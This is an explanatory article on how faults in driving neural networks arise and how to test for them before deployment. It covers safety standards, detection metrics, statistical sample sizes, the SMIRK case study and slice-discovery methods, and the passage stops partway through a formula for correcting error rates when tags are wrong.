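# Faults in neural networks for driving and how to find them before deployment

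## What a fault in a driving network is

Self-driving cars, and many that only assist a human driver, use neural networks to recognise what is around them and, increasingly, to choose how to drive. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers learned from examples, rather than from rules an engineer wrote. It can perform well on average and still fail on particular kinds of input, such as pedestrians half hidden by parked cars or road signs with stickers on them.

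A fault is a property of a trained network that makes it give wrong outputs for some set of inputs, and a failure is a wrong output on one input. Testers observe failures and have to infer the fault behind them, then judge whether it could make the car behave dangerously. Broken hardware and ordinary programming errors can also make a car malfunction, but engineers look for those with other methods.

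### How a network learns

*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) defines a deep neural network as consisting of layers. Each layer takes in data, processes it, applies an activation function and passes the result on. The output of the last layer is the prediction. In a network that detects objects, the input might be the pixel values of a camera image and the output a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. How each layer processes its input depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a driving network can have many millions of them.

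Training sets the weights. Developers collect images and label each one with the correct answer, such as a box around every pedestrian. The network makes a prediction for a labelled image, and a formula called the loss function expresses the gap between prediction and label as a single number. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this number. After many repetitions, the predictions match the labels on most of the training images. Developers then score the network on a test set of labelled images that they kept out of training. The score applies only to images like those in the test set, so if the set contains no snow, the score doesn't show how well the network performs in snow.

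The loss function can introduce faults. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Bosch point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024) that standard loss functions give every example the same weight. The usual classification loss doesn't account for danger, so labelling a person as road can add no more to the loss than labelling a bus as a truck. Rare cases also contribute little to the total loss. Street recordings contain fewer wheelchair users than walking pedestrians, so a network can reach a low loss while doing badly on wheelchair users.

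### Three ways to use a network in a car

The traditional design is a chain of separate modules for perception, prediction of what other road users will do, planning and control. A perception network turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a description of the surroundings, which later modules use. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* that errors in perception pass down the chain and can grow on the way.

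An end-to-end driving model maps sensor data directly to a path or to steering and speed. The path is usually a short series of points that the car should reach at set times over the next few seconds. Developers train these models largely by imitation, where the label is what a human driver did in the recorded situation, or by reinforcement learning, where the model tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. Hu and colleagues describe the resulting models as hard to interpret and fragile in situations that are rare in the training data.

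Some driving models also handle language. A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text, so it can answer a question about a street scene. A vision-language-action model also produces a driving action. Hu and colleagues write this as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)), where *x* is the inputs (camera images, an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and the car's own speed), *F* is the vision-language model, and *H* is the component that converts its internal result into an action. Some designs use one model for everything, while others use a slow vision-language model to guide a separate, faster planner.

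Cars on the road mix these approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the hybrid used in the company's robotaxis. One network combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, while a vision-language model interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane. A decoder turns the results of both into a path, and a separate layer checks the path before the car follows it. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA runs an end-to-end system alongside a classical safety system. In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* that the ride-hailing firm Bolt has chosen NVIDIA's Alpamayo software for at least 25,000 robotaxis. Alpamayo combines what NVIDIA calls "reasoning AI" with classical perception and planning.

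For a tester, the main difference between perception networks and end-to-end models is what counts as a right answer. A perception network is either right or wrong about whether a recorded image shows a cyclist at a given spot. There may be several good paths past a parked van, so an end-to-end model has not necessarily failed if its path differs from the human driver's. Some models' output is also partly random, so the same input can produce different paths and a single run provides little evidence. By contrast, *AutoE2E* (2026) is an end-to-end model with no language component that always gives the same output for the same input.

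### Why reading the code does not help

If a programmer means to make the car brake when an obstacle is less than ten metres away but types "more than" instead, a colleague who reads that line can see the mistake. The code of a perception network has no such line. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results and applies activation functions. A network that reliably finds children runs the same code as one that misses them. The two differ only in their weights, and no single weight stands for "child".

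Abrecht and colleagues write that engineers implement a rule-based algorithm explicitly, whereas training implements a network's function implicitly. Developers choose the data, the loss function and the arrangement of layers, but these choices do not fully determine the result. Two networks can reach the same score and have completely different faults, none of them obvious. Test results therefore apply only to the particular set of weights tested, and a retrained network needs to be tested again even if its code has not changed.

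There is also no full specification to check the network against. Nobody can describe in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, which is why developers use a network for the job. That leaves what Abrecht and colleagues call "mostly statistical tests of a black box".

Safety standards make a similar distinction. The ISO 26262 series covers electronic systems that malfunction. ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (ISO, 2022), covers systems that work as built but still cause danger, for example because they cannot perceive their surroundings correctly. ISO 21448 calls a fault in a trained network a *functional insufficiency* and a failure an *output insufficiency*, and uses "fault" only for the defects that ISO 26262 covers. This wording may change, since a second edition of ISO 21448 was at the working-draft stage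 in July 2026.

### From a sticker to a missed stop

ISO 21448 also models how a fault leads to danger. A *triggering condition*, a specific circumstance in the scene or the sensor, activates the fault. The fault then produces a failure, which may contribute to hazardous vehicle behaviour.

Abrecht and colleagues illustrate the chain with a car approaching a stop sign. The triggering condition is an adversarial patch in the scene, a pattern that an attacker has designed to mislead a network. The patch activates a fault in the network that detects traffic signs, and the network's output changes drastically although the sign still means the same thing. The failure is that the network does not report the sign. The hazardous behaviour that may follow is that the car does not stop.

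Any of these steps may also not happen. Without the patch, the fault stays dormant, and a test on ordinary photographs of stop signs would not reveal it. In a second example from Abrecht and colleagues, the car meets a sign that requires it to stop, but the training data did not include that design. The network may not recognise the sign, and the car may drive on. But if the network mistakes it for another sign that requires a stop, the car still stops, so the failure does no harm.

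Both examples can end in the same failure, a stop sign that the network does not recognise, but they need different repairs. More pictures of the unfamiliar sign would do little against the patch. This is why it helps to look for the fault and its trigger instead of just collecting wrong outputs. A system can also detect a hazard that does not exist. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway.

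Two kinds of test cover different parts of this chain. A *model-level test* can find failures by running the network on recorded or generated inputs and scoring its outputs, with no vehicle responding to them. A *closed-loop test* lets the outputs move a simulated or real vehicle, so each decision changes what the sensors pick up next. It can find driving failures, in which the vehicle itself behaves wrongly. If a network misses a stop sign at 80 metres but detects it at 50, a model-level test records a failure at 80 metres, while a closed-loop test at city speed may well show the car stopping in time.

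Conversely, an end-to-end model can closely match recorded human driving, frame by frame, and still drift out of its lane when it controls the car, because each small error brings it to a position slightly different from any in the recordings. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares testing on replayed data to stepping into a video, where the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the car. Still, most searches for faults begin with model-level tests because they are much cheaper to run and show which network went wrong.

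### How testers count failures

A detector reports boxes, and a tester must first decide whether each one matches a real object. The usual measure is *intersection over union*, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the reported box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the intersection over union is 0.6. This counts as a detection if the threshold is 0.5, but as both a miss and a false alarm if it is 0.7, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without its threshold.

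Suppose a set of images contains 10 pedestrians and the detector reports 12, of which 8 match real ones. *Recall* is the share of real objects that the detector reports, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The *miss rate* is the share it misses, here 20%. *Precision* is the share of reports that are correct, here 8 of 12, or 67%. The four reports that match no pedestrian are ghost objects, and a car might brake for them without reason.

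Precision and recall depend on how confident the detector must be before a box counts. A stricter setting usually removes ghosts and adds misses. *Average precision* summarizes performance across all settings for one class of object. Suppose there are four real cyclists, and the detector's reports, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. It never finds the fourth cyclist. Precision at each correct report is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the missed cyclist counts as zero. The average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. *Mean average precision* is the mean over all classes. If the only classes are cars, at 0.91, and cyclists, at 0.69, it is 0.80.

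That last figure already obscures the weaker class, and the problem gets worse inside a class. Suppose a detector misses 500 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set, a miss rate of 5%. Of the 10,000, 200 are partly hidden by parked cars, and the detector misses 40% of those. A group of inputs that share a describable property, like these 200 pedestrians, is called a *slice*. This slice accounts for only 80 of the 500 misses. The other 420 misses are among the remaining 9,800 pedestrians, a miss rate of 4.3%.

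If developers repaired the fault so that the detector missed hidden pedestrians no more often than others, the overall miss rate would fall from 5% to 4.3%. If the detector instead missed all 200 hidden pedestrians, the rate would rise to 6.2%. Neither change would stand out in a summary score, but a person stepping out between parked cars would almost certainly be detected in the first case and never in the second. A different detector with the same 5% miss rate but evenly spread errors would miss about 10 of the 200.

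The make-up of the test set can also hide faults. Abrecht and colleagues warn that too many large, unobstructed objects in the set make the average score look better than the network's performance on the road. They also object to counting all objects equally, since a nearby pedestrian usually matters more to the car's next move than a distant one.

### Classes of fault

There is no agreed way to classify these faults. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, use five general limitations of networks, including lack of robustness and lack of plausibility, while Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen sources of faults. Grouping faults by what sets them off is more useful for choosing tests, because that determines which test can find them. The classes below overlap. Flickering, for example, is brittleness that shows up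 over time. Planted triggers differ somewhat from the other classes because an attacker creates them deliberately by adding manipulated images to the training data.

| Fault class | Example of a trigger | Kind of test that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak slice | A pedestrian partly hidden by a parked car | Separate scores for each group of cases in existing data |
| Brittleness | Rain, blur or a sticker that leaves the meaning of the scene unchanged | Comparison of outputs before and after a controlled change to the input |
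| Flickering detections | Slight differences between consecutive video frames | A check on whether the network keeps reporting the same object from frame to frame |
| Unfamiliar object | A type of vehicle that did not exist when developers collected the data | Scenes with objects that the training data lacks |
| Shortcut | An object without the background or companion object that usually goes with it | Images that separate the object from the cue |
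| Misplaced confidence | An unfamiliar input that the network gets wrong with a high confidence score | Comparison of confidence scores with the share of correct answers |
| Planted trigger | A small mark that an attacker has tied to a wrong label | Inspection of the training data, and a search for small patterns that change the output on many images |

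## Deciding what to test and what counts as passing

A test specification starts from the operational design domain, the stated conditions (roads, weather, time of day, traffic) in which a driving system should work. It lists cases from that domain, the right answer for each case and a limit on failures. "The detector reliably detects pedestrians" is too vague to test. "In daylight on dry roads, the detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians within 50 metres" is nearly testable, but someone still has to decide who counts as a pedestrian, what counts as a miss and how many pedestrians the test needs. For *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers, whose seven main demands included more comprehensive testing criteria.

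### What the standards require

Under ISO 21448, developers identify hazardous vehicle behaviour, look for conditions that could trigger it and test known dangerous scenarios. They must also show that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptably small. Abrecht and colleagues note that developers must also keep monitoring the system after release.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. Developers use it together with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, 2025). ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving a network's safety requirements from, among other things, the network's function, the safety requirements that the system design assigns to it, the range of inputs it will meet, and faults found during operation (*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, 2026). Developers must also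 check the quality and coverage of their training and test data, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025).

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, in which the car drives itself under set conditions and a human takes over on request. According to the paper, ISO 21448 suggests breaking down a limit on the risk from such a vehicle into limits for its components, but is vague about how to do it. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already done it. On this account, neither document sets a maximum miss rate for a pedestrian detector, so the developer has to derive and defend one.

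### From accident rates to a limit

For BMW's system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, Werling and colleagues start from a *positive risk balance*, meaning that people should suffer fewer injuries with the system on than with human drivers. In their simplified example, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, a combined rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The system must stay below this rate by a chosen safety factor.

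For sudden events, such as another car cutting in, they calculate the injury rate by multiplying how often the event occurs, how likely the system is to react wrongly, how likely a wrong reaction is to cause a collision, and how likely a collision is to injure someone. A team that sets a target injury rate and knows the other three numbers can work out how likely a wrong reaction is allowed to be. For example, if the team wants the system to be three times as safe as human drivers, that leaves 5 × 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour, of which it might allot a fifth, 10⁻⁸, to cut-ins. If a cut-in occurs once in 100 hours, half of all wrong reactions end in a collision and 1 collision in 100 causes a severe injury, the probability of a wrong reaction must be no more than 10⁻⁸ / (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.0002, or once in 5,000 cut-ins. An error in any of these inputs makes the limit wrong. If collisions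 cause severe injuries ten times as often as the team assumed, the limit should be ten times stricter.

A single network may be allowed to fail more often if other sensors can make up for its failures. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes when at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If their failures are independent, the combined system fails about once in 90,000 encounters. Confirming that rate by testing the whole system would take about 100 times as much data. But if heavy fog blinds two sensors at once, the actual failure rate is much higher. Werling and colleagues therefore recommend using different types of sensor and training their networks on separate data.

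Narrowing the operational design domain can also change the accident rate a system has to beat. A system that switches itself off in rain needs no tests in rain, but human drivers probably have fewer accidents on dry roads, so the rate it has to beat may be lower.

### Fourteen concerns to check

A limit on failures is of little use if the test data are wrong or the test leaves out whole kinds of input. Abrecht and colleagues describe fourteen sources of faults, which they call *safety concerns*, and these serve as a checklist. They fall into four categories: the open world the car drives in, the data, the network itself, and its evaluation. The table lists them in plain words, with the most direct check for each.

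| Category | Concern | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | Nobody can specify the operational design domain in full detail | Process: expert review, and recording in varied real conditions |
| Open world | The data miss parts of the domain | Data: counts for each condition |
| Open world | The world changes after training | Process: monitoring on the road |
| Data | Information leaks between training and test data | Data: search for shared sequences and places |
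| Data | Labels are wrong or imprecise | Data: second labelling of a sample |
| Data | Some groups are scarce or overrepresented | Model: separate scores for each group |
| Data | The data come from other cameras, regions or simulators than the car will meet | Model: scores on recordings from the car's own sensors |
| Network | Training choices have side effects | Process: written reasons for each choice, with evidence |
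| Network | Confidence scores are unreliable | Model: comparison of confidence with correctness |
| Network | Harmless changes to the input alter the output | Model: controlled changes to the input |
| Network | People cannot follow how the network reaches an output | Process: safety arguments that do not depend on an explanation |
| Evaluation | Intended, specified and learned behaviour differ | Process: joint review by safety and machine-learning engineers |
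| Evaluation | Scores ignore danger | Process: choice of metrics and limits |
| Evaluation | Nobody knows what the network does in rare cases | Model: separate sets of rare cases |

Running the network is the main check for only five of the fourteen. Three others need a data audit, and six depend on how the team works. A detector with an excellent score may still be unsafe if half the test images also appeared in its training data, and running it again on the same images won't reveal the overlap.

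The checklist doesn't rank its fourteen concerns. In their risk assessment of April 2026, Pavlitska and colleagues rank five general limitations of networks instead. Their security analysis combines the harm an attacker could do with how feasible the attack is. They rate poor generalization to unfamiliar data and lack of robustness as high risks, lack of explainability and implausible outputs (such as pedestrians floating in mid-air) as medium, and lack of efficiency, which makes a network respond too slowly, as medium to low. They assigned these levels by their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. The ratings are enough to justify testing unfamiliar scenes and altered images early, but not to justify leaving out a limit on response time, since a late prediction can have the same effect as a false one, as Abrecht and colleagues point out.

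### Which objects count, and how much

The operational design domain determines which classes of object to test. A test for a motorway system needs lorries, motorcycles and the occasional person standing beside a broken-down car. Before anyone sees the results, the specification has to settle borderline cases, such as whether a person on an electric scooter is a pedestrian and how much of a body must be visible before the detector has to report it.

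The distance at which a detector must spot obstacles depends on the car's speed. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 62 metres from 100 km/h. A detector that is flawless up to 50 metres might therefore be good enough for a city street but not for a country road.

Within that range, some pedestrians matter more than others. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, give each pedestrian a weight between 0 and 1, using the distance *d* and the *time to collision* *t*. They define *t* as the earliest moment at which the car and the pedestrian could reach the same place. The formulas are

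distance weight = 1 − (*d* / *d*max)²

collision weight = 1 − (*t* / *t*max)²

total weight = (2 × collision weight + distance weight) / 3

The distance weight is zero beyond *d*max, and the collision weight is zero beyond *t*max. The collision weight counts double because it accounts for movement. The distance weight is included because a very slow car can reach so little space in the next few seconds that a pedestrian right beside it may not appear to be at risk.

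If *d*max is 50 metres and *t*max is 4 seconds, a pedestrian 10 metres away with a time to collision of 1 second gets a weight of 0.95, and one 40 metres away with a time to collision of 3.6 seconds gets 0.25. If the detector misses one of the two, the ordinary miss rate is 50%, whichever one it misses. A weighted miss rate, which is the missed weight divided by the total weight, is 79% if the detector misses the nearer pedestrian and 21% if it misses the farther one.

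Lyssenko and colleagues use these weights in training, but they suit testing just as well. *EPSM* (2025), a newer perception metric, also accounts for how severe a collision with the missed object would be. All such weights involve judgements, such as counting collision risk double, and a weighted average can still hide a few terrible misses among many good detections. It is safer to report the weighted score alongside a separate limit on missed pedestrians in the car's immediate path.

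### Where the right answers come from

Every test case needs a criterion for passing. For a perception network, this is usually agreement with a label, which may come from a person drawing boxes, a lidar measurement, another algorithm or a simulator. An end-to-end driving model has no single right path, so the specification has to limit the result, for example by ruling out collisions and requiring a minimum distance from cyclists. Checking these limits properly requires a closed-loop test.

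Labels from any source can be wrong. Lyssenko and colleagues found an example in nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. Its labels are three-dimensional boxes, which users project onto the camera images. Some boxes for people visible only in the side cameras' images also appeared in the front camera's images, so a detector that correctly reported nobody there would have been counted as missing a person. The team removed every box whose centre lay outside the front camera's 70° field of view.

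Even a small share of such errors can make a good detector fail a strict limit. In a test with 3,000 labelled pedestrians and a limit of 1 miss in 1,000, just 15 labels for pedestrians who aren't there would give a perfect detector a miss rate of 0.5%, five times the limit. Missing labels are more dangerous. If a labeller overlooks a person in dark clothes under a bridge and the detector does too, the score doesn't change. If the detector does find that person, the test counts a false detection. Reviewers therefore need to recheck the cases where the detector and the labels disagree, as well as a random sample of the apparent successes.

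### Keeping test data out of training

Leakage happens when information from the test data influences development. In driving data, the usual cause is randomly splitting frames from the same video between the training and test sets. If a ten-second clip of a cyclist in an orange jacket is split this way, the network is tested on the same cyclist, street and light it was trained on. It may score well on that cyclist and still fail on cyclists who weren't in the training data.

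The remedy is to split data by sequence, and preferably by place. Abrecht and colleagues point out that Cityscapes, a widely used set of street images, assigns each city to a single part of the data. They also warn that leakage can occur more slowly, when developers test one version after another on the same images and keep the best, because this partly selects for versions that happen to do well on those images. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting the development team's access to the final test data.

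### How many cases a limit demands

Suppose a network fails on a share *p* of cases. If the cases are independent, the probability of *n* correct results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were higher, a run with no failures would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. A limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a failure (exactly 2,995), and a limit of 1 in 5,000 needs about 15,000. If one case fails, the 1 in 1,000 limit needs about 4,700 cases in total, and if two fail, it needs about 6,300. The team has to set the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good invalidates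 the bound.

Werling and colleagues use a different formula for their risk calculations, (failures + 1) / (cases + 2). After 1,000 cases without a failure, it gives a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, whereas the upper bound is 3 in 1,000. Their formula gives an average estimate, which suits a calculation that combines many uncertain numbers, but a tester needs the upper bound to claim that a network meets a limit.

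Each group that has its own limit needs the full count. If pedestrians partly hidden by parked cars make up 2% of all pedestrians, a team would have to record about 150,000 pedestrians to obtain 3,000 hidden ones. It can instead look for hidden pedestrians or stage encounters on a test track. Werling and colleagues suggest 1,000 staged cut-ins, with speeds and angles drawn at random from recordings made by ordinary cars. The cases must still resemble those on the road, or the bound will apply only to the test track.

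Video makes it easy to overestimate *n*. At 10 frames per second, a pedestrian who is in view for 5 seconds appears in 50 frames, nearly all alike. A detector that misses her in one frame will probably miss her in the next, so 3,000 frames without a miss may cover only 60 encounters. The upper bound is then 3/60, or 5%, instead of 0.1%.

The effective number of cases may lie between the number of encounters and the number of frames. Statisticians estimate it as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the total number of frames, *m* is the number of frames per encounter and *r* is the correlation between results in the same encounter. With 50 frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 118 independent cases, which gives a bound of 2.5%. However, *r* can't be estimated from a test with no failures, so the cautious choice is to count encounters. Counting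 encounters also suits the purpose of the test, since one missed frame seldom decides whether the car stops in time.

### A published specification: SMIRK

Few companies publish a complete specification with its results. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published both in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. They limited its operational design domain to a single-lane country road on a clear day, with the car going no faster than 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

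SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car would hit within 4 seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and a second network, the filter, rejects objects that look unlike the training data. The car brakes if the first network detects a pedestrian and the filter does not reject it. The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking when there is none, and wrote six numerical requirements. They took the 93% detection target from an example in published guidance rather than deriving it from accident rates.

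Three of the simulator's eight human figures were used for development, two for internal tests and three for the final test. Engineers from a company that had not worked on the network ran the final test on 208,884 images. The table shows how the detector performed on the first four requirements, with and without the filter.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
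| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as scored | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK met the other two requirements easily. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds, against a limit of 100.

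Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. The detector alone does not, because it produces twice as many false detections as the limit allows. Adding the filter brings false detections within the limit, but it is doubtful that the system meets the fourth requirement. Under the specification, the detector may miss the pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-frame runs, but the results apply a limit of 3%. The complete system's rate is 2.3%, which is within the limit used in the results but above the one in the specification.

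The percentages also depend on the denominator. The 96.1% is a share of all images within 80 metres, including about 5,900 that contain no pedestrian. Recall, which counts only pedestrians, is 99.9% for the detector alone and 98.0% with the filter.

The filter cuts false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it also rejects 2,762 pedestrians whom the detector had found, all within 50 metres of the car. SMIRK still passes because the pass marks allow 7% misses. Of the rejected pedestrians, 2,546 are images of one figure, a male construction worker. The three figures in the development data wore casual or business clothes, so the filter may well have treated work clothes as a sign that the object was not a pedestrian.

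The 208,884 images are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the pedestrians come from only 1,848 simulated scenes, with about 110 images each, and from only three figures. There is even less evidence on ghost braking, since the final test set has only 40 scenes with a cube or a pyramid in place of a pedestrian. The filter rejected the shape in all 40, but even if those scenes were a random sample, that result would only put the failure rate below about 7%.

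For tests of the whole system, the team varied the pedestrian's position, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the car's speed. They chose 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations, intending to include every pair of values at least once, but 25 is too few because six appearances and five directions alone make 30 pairs. SMIRK braked as soon as the radar raised the alarm in all 25 tests, yet it still hit the pedestrian in two of them, once at almost full speed. Neither collision violates the top safety requirement, which is that SMIRK start braking when a collision is imminent, not that it avoid the collision.

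The system with its filter does worst when the pedestrian is entering or leaving the picture and touches its edge, missing 22% of pedestrians in the 1,031 images of this kind. Borg and colleagues had singled out this group in advance and recorded the weakness, but they set no separate limit for it. The 7% limit applies only to the average over all pedestrians within 50 metres.

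## Finding the groups of cases on which a model fails

A team can foresee trouble with pedestrians at the edge of the picture, but some weaknesses are hard to foresee, such as the SMIRK filter's trouble with one figure in work clothes. *Slice discovery* is the search through existing recordings for groups of cases on which a network does poorly, without a complete list of groups to check. It needs labelled data and the network's outputs on that data, but no new driving.

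### From a set of errors to a slice

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) sets two conditions for a useful slice, or group of cases. The network must do worse on it than on other data, and the cases must be *coherent*, meaning that they match a concept a person can understand. If a detector misses 500 pedestrians, a group of all 500 has an error rate of 100% but does not explain the misses. "Pedestrians carrying umbrellas" could meet both conditions. With such a description, a team can look for more cases, check whether the weakness is real and decide whether it matters in the operational design domain.

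A description of a group of failures also has to be checked against the cases the model got right. Suppose a test set contains 400 stop signs in snow and the detector misses 20 of them, or 5%, the same share as in dry weather. A tool that displays those 20 images side by side makes snow look like the cause. Comparing the error rate over all 400 signs with the rate in dry weather shows that snow doesn't make misses more common.

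### Grouping similar images

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called a representation. Similar images tend to get similar lists, so a program can treat the lists as points in a space and look for regions where errors are common.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search the last hidden layer of the network under test. Their method gives each image a weight that depends on its distance from a chosen centre:

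weight = max(1 − *τ* × distance², 0)

A large *τ* makes the spotlight narrow. The program adjusts the centre and *τ* to make the weighted average loss as high as possible while keeping the total weight above a minimum. For image networks, this minimum was 2% of the data. Without it, the spotlight would shrink to the single worst image. On a network that guesses gender from photographs of faces, the first five spotlights picked out side views, young children, faces in shadow or partly covered, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The method supplies only the images, so the researchers had to name the groups themselves.

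Domino represents images as points in the space of a separate network, such as CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text and places a picture close to sentences that describe it. Domino groups images that lie close together and on which the tested network makes similar errors, then describes each group with phrases that lie near it. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried it on 1,235 tasks, each with a known group of cases on which the network did poorly, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found that group in only 36% of the tasks, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. None of the tasks involved a driving network.

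With both methods, cases that are close together in the space may not share any property a person would name. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 202,599 photographs of celebrities. The correct answer was always "person", and the network was wrong for 5.6% of the photographs. Existing human labels for features such as hats and beards made it possible to calculate the weakest slices, nearly all of which involved hats. Domino's worst group contained 64% of all the errors and had descriptions such as "a photo of the vocalist person". Spotlight's worst group had an error rate of 92%, but it had no description and overlapped by only about a third with any of the five weakest known slices.

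People also misread the groups. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of everyday photographs to 15 computer-science students. In each group, a network had often overlooked an object, such as a train or a giraffe. The students wrote down what they thought the photographs in each group had in common. The researchers looked for other photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that object. They found enough photographs to check 136 descriptions, and 51% of these were correct. The figure was 73% for groups from Domino, 49% for groups from a similar method called PlaneSpot and 35% for errors picked at random. The difference between PlaneSpot and random errors was not statistically significant.

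Even when a student's description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown, it was correct only 60% of the time, about the same as for all groups from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods themselves cause these mistakes. Both select for errors, so they may pick the failures out of a larger group on which the network does well overall, as with the snowy stop signs. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the groups. A description of a group found by a clustering tool is therefore a guess to check on new images before collecting more footage based on it.

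### Tagging images and searching the combinations

The alternative is to describe the cases before searching for groups. A program or a person tags every object with properties such as "night", "partly hidden" or "dark clothing", and an algorithm looks for combinations of tags with a high error rate. The tags then describe each group it finds.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, developed such a search for data in tables. It has to balance error against size, since a slice containing a single missed pedestrian has an error rate of 100%. The score is

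*α* × (slice error − overall error) / overall error − (1 − *α*) × (all cases − slice cases) / slice cases

The usual value of *α* is 0.95. If a detector has an overall error of 5.7%, a slice with an error of 22% that makes up 14% of the cases scores about 2.4. A slice with the same error but only 1% of the cases scores about −2.2, so the search ignores it. A rare group can therefore be very dangerous and still rank low. Adding a tag to a combination cannot add cases, so once a combination is too small, the algorithm can skip every longer combination that contains it.

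*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) applied the same idea to images. A version of GPT proposes properties of the object, its background and the picture as a whole, then tags the images. The search reports combinations of tags that have at least 10 cases and on which the network scores at least 0.2 below its average. For detectors, the score is the average intersection over union. On cars and pedestrians from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, the search reported between 2,014 and 4,808 such combinations of three tags for each of four detectors.

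These thousands of slices overlap, so each one isn't a separate fault. An object with tags for 20 properties belongs to 1,140 different combinations of three, so a few badly detected cars can appear in hundreds of slices. Chen and colleagues also compared the worst tenth of each detector's slices and found an average overlap of 86%, which they attribute to the difficulty of the task itself. If a pedestrian is barely visible, adding a second type of sensor may help more than changing the detector.

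Tagging has two weaknesses. A search can only find slices that the tags describe, so without a tag for umbrellas it can't single out the images that contain them. The tags may also be wrong. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked the tags on pedestrians in driving data and found that some were wrong about half the time. Chen and colleagues expect wrong tags to matter little because a few wrongly tagged images hardly change a slice's average, but that reasoning doesn't cover tags with so many errors.

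### Correcting for wrong tags

The Systematic Weakness Detector, a method by Gannamaneni and colleagues, starts with a list of properties based on the operational design domain, such as age, clothing colour and whether something hides part of the person. The program cuts each pedestrian out of the image, and CLIP chooses the description that fits best, for example "young" or "adult". People then check 60 cut-outs for each tag to estimate how often the tag is right. SliceLine searches all single tags and pairs of tags twice, once with the observed error rates and once with corrected ones, and the program merges the two sets of results.

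The correction is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose the property is "carries an umbrella". Of the pedestrians with the tag, 80% really have an umbrella, and of those without the tag, 90% really have none. The detector misses 20% of the first group and 5% of the second. Both groups are mixtures. If *a* is the true error for people with umbrellas and *b* the true error for people without, then

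0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 0.20

0.1*a* + 0.9*b* = 0.05

Solving for *a* gives the general formula

corrected error = (*E*₁ × *p*₀ − *E*₀ × (1 − *p*₁)) / (*p*₁ + *p*₀ − 1)

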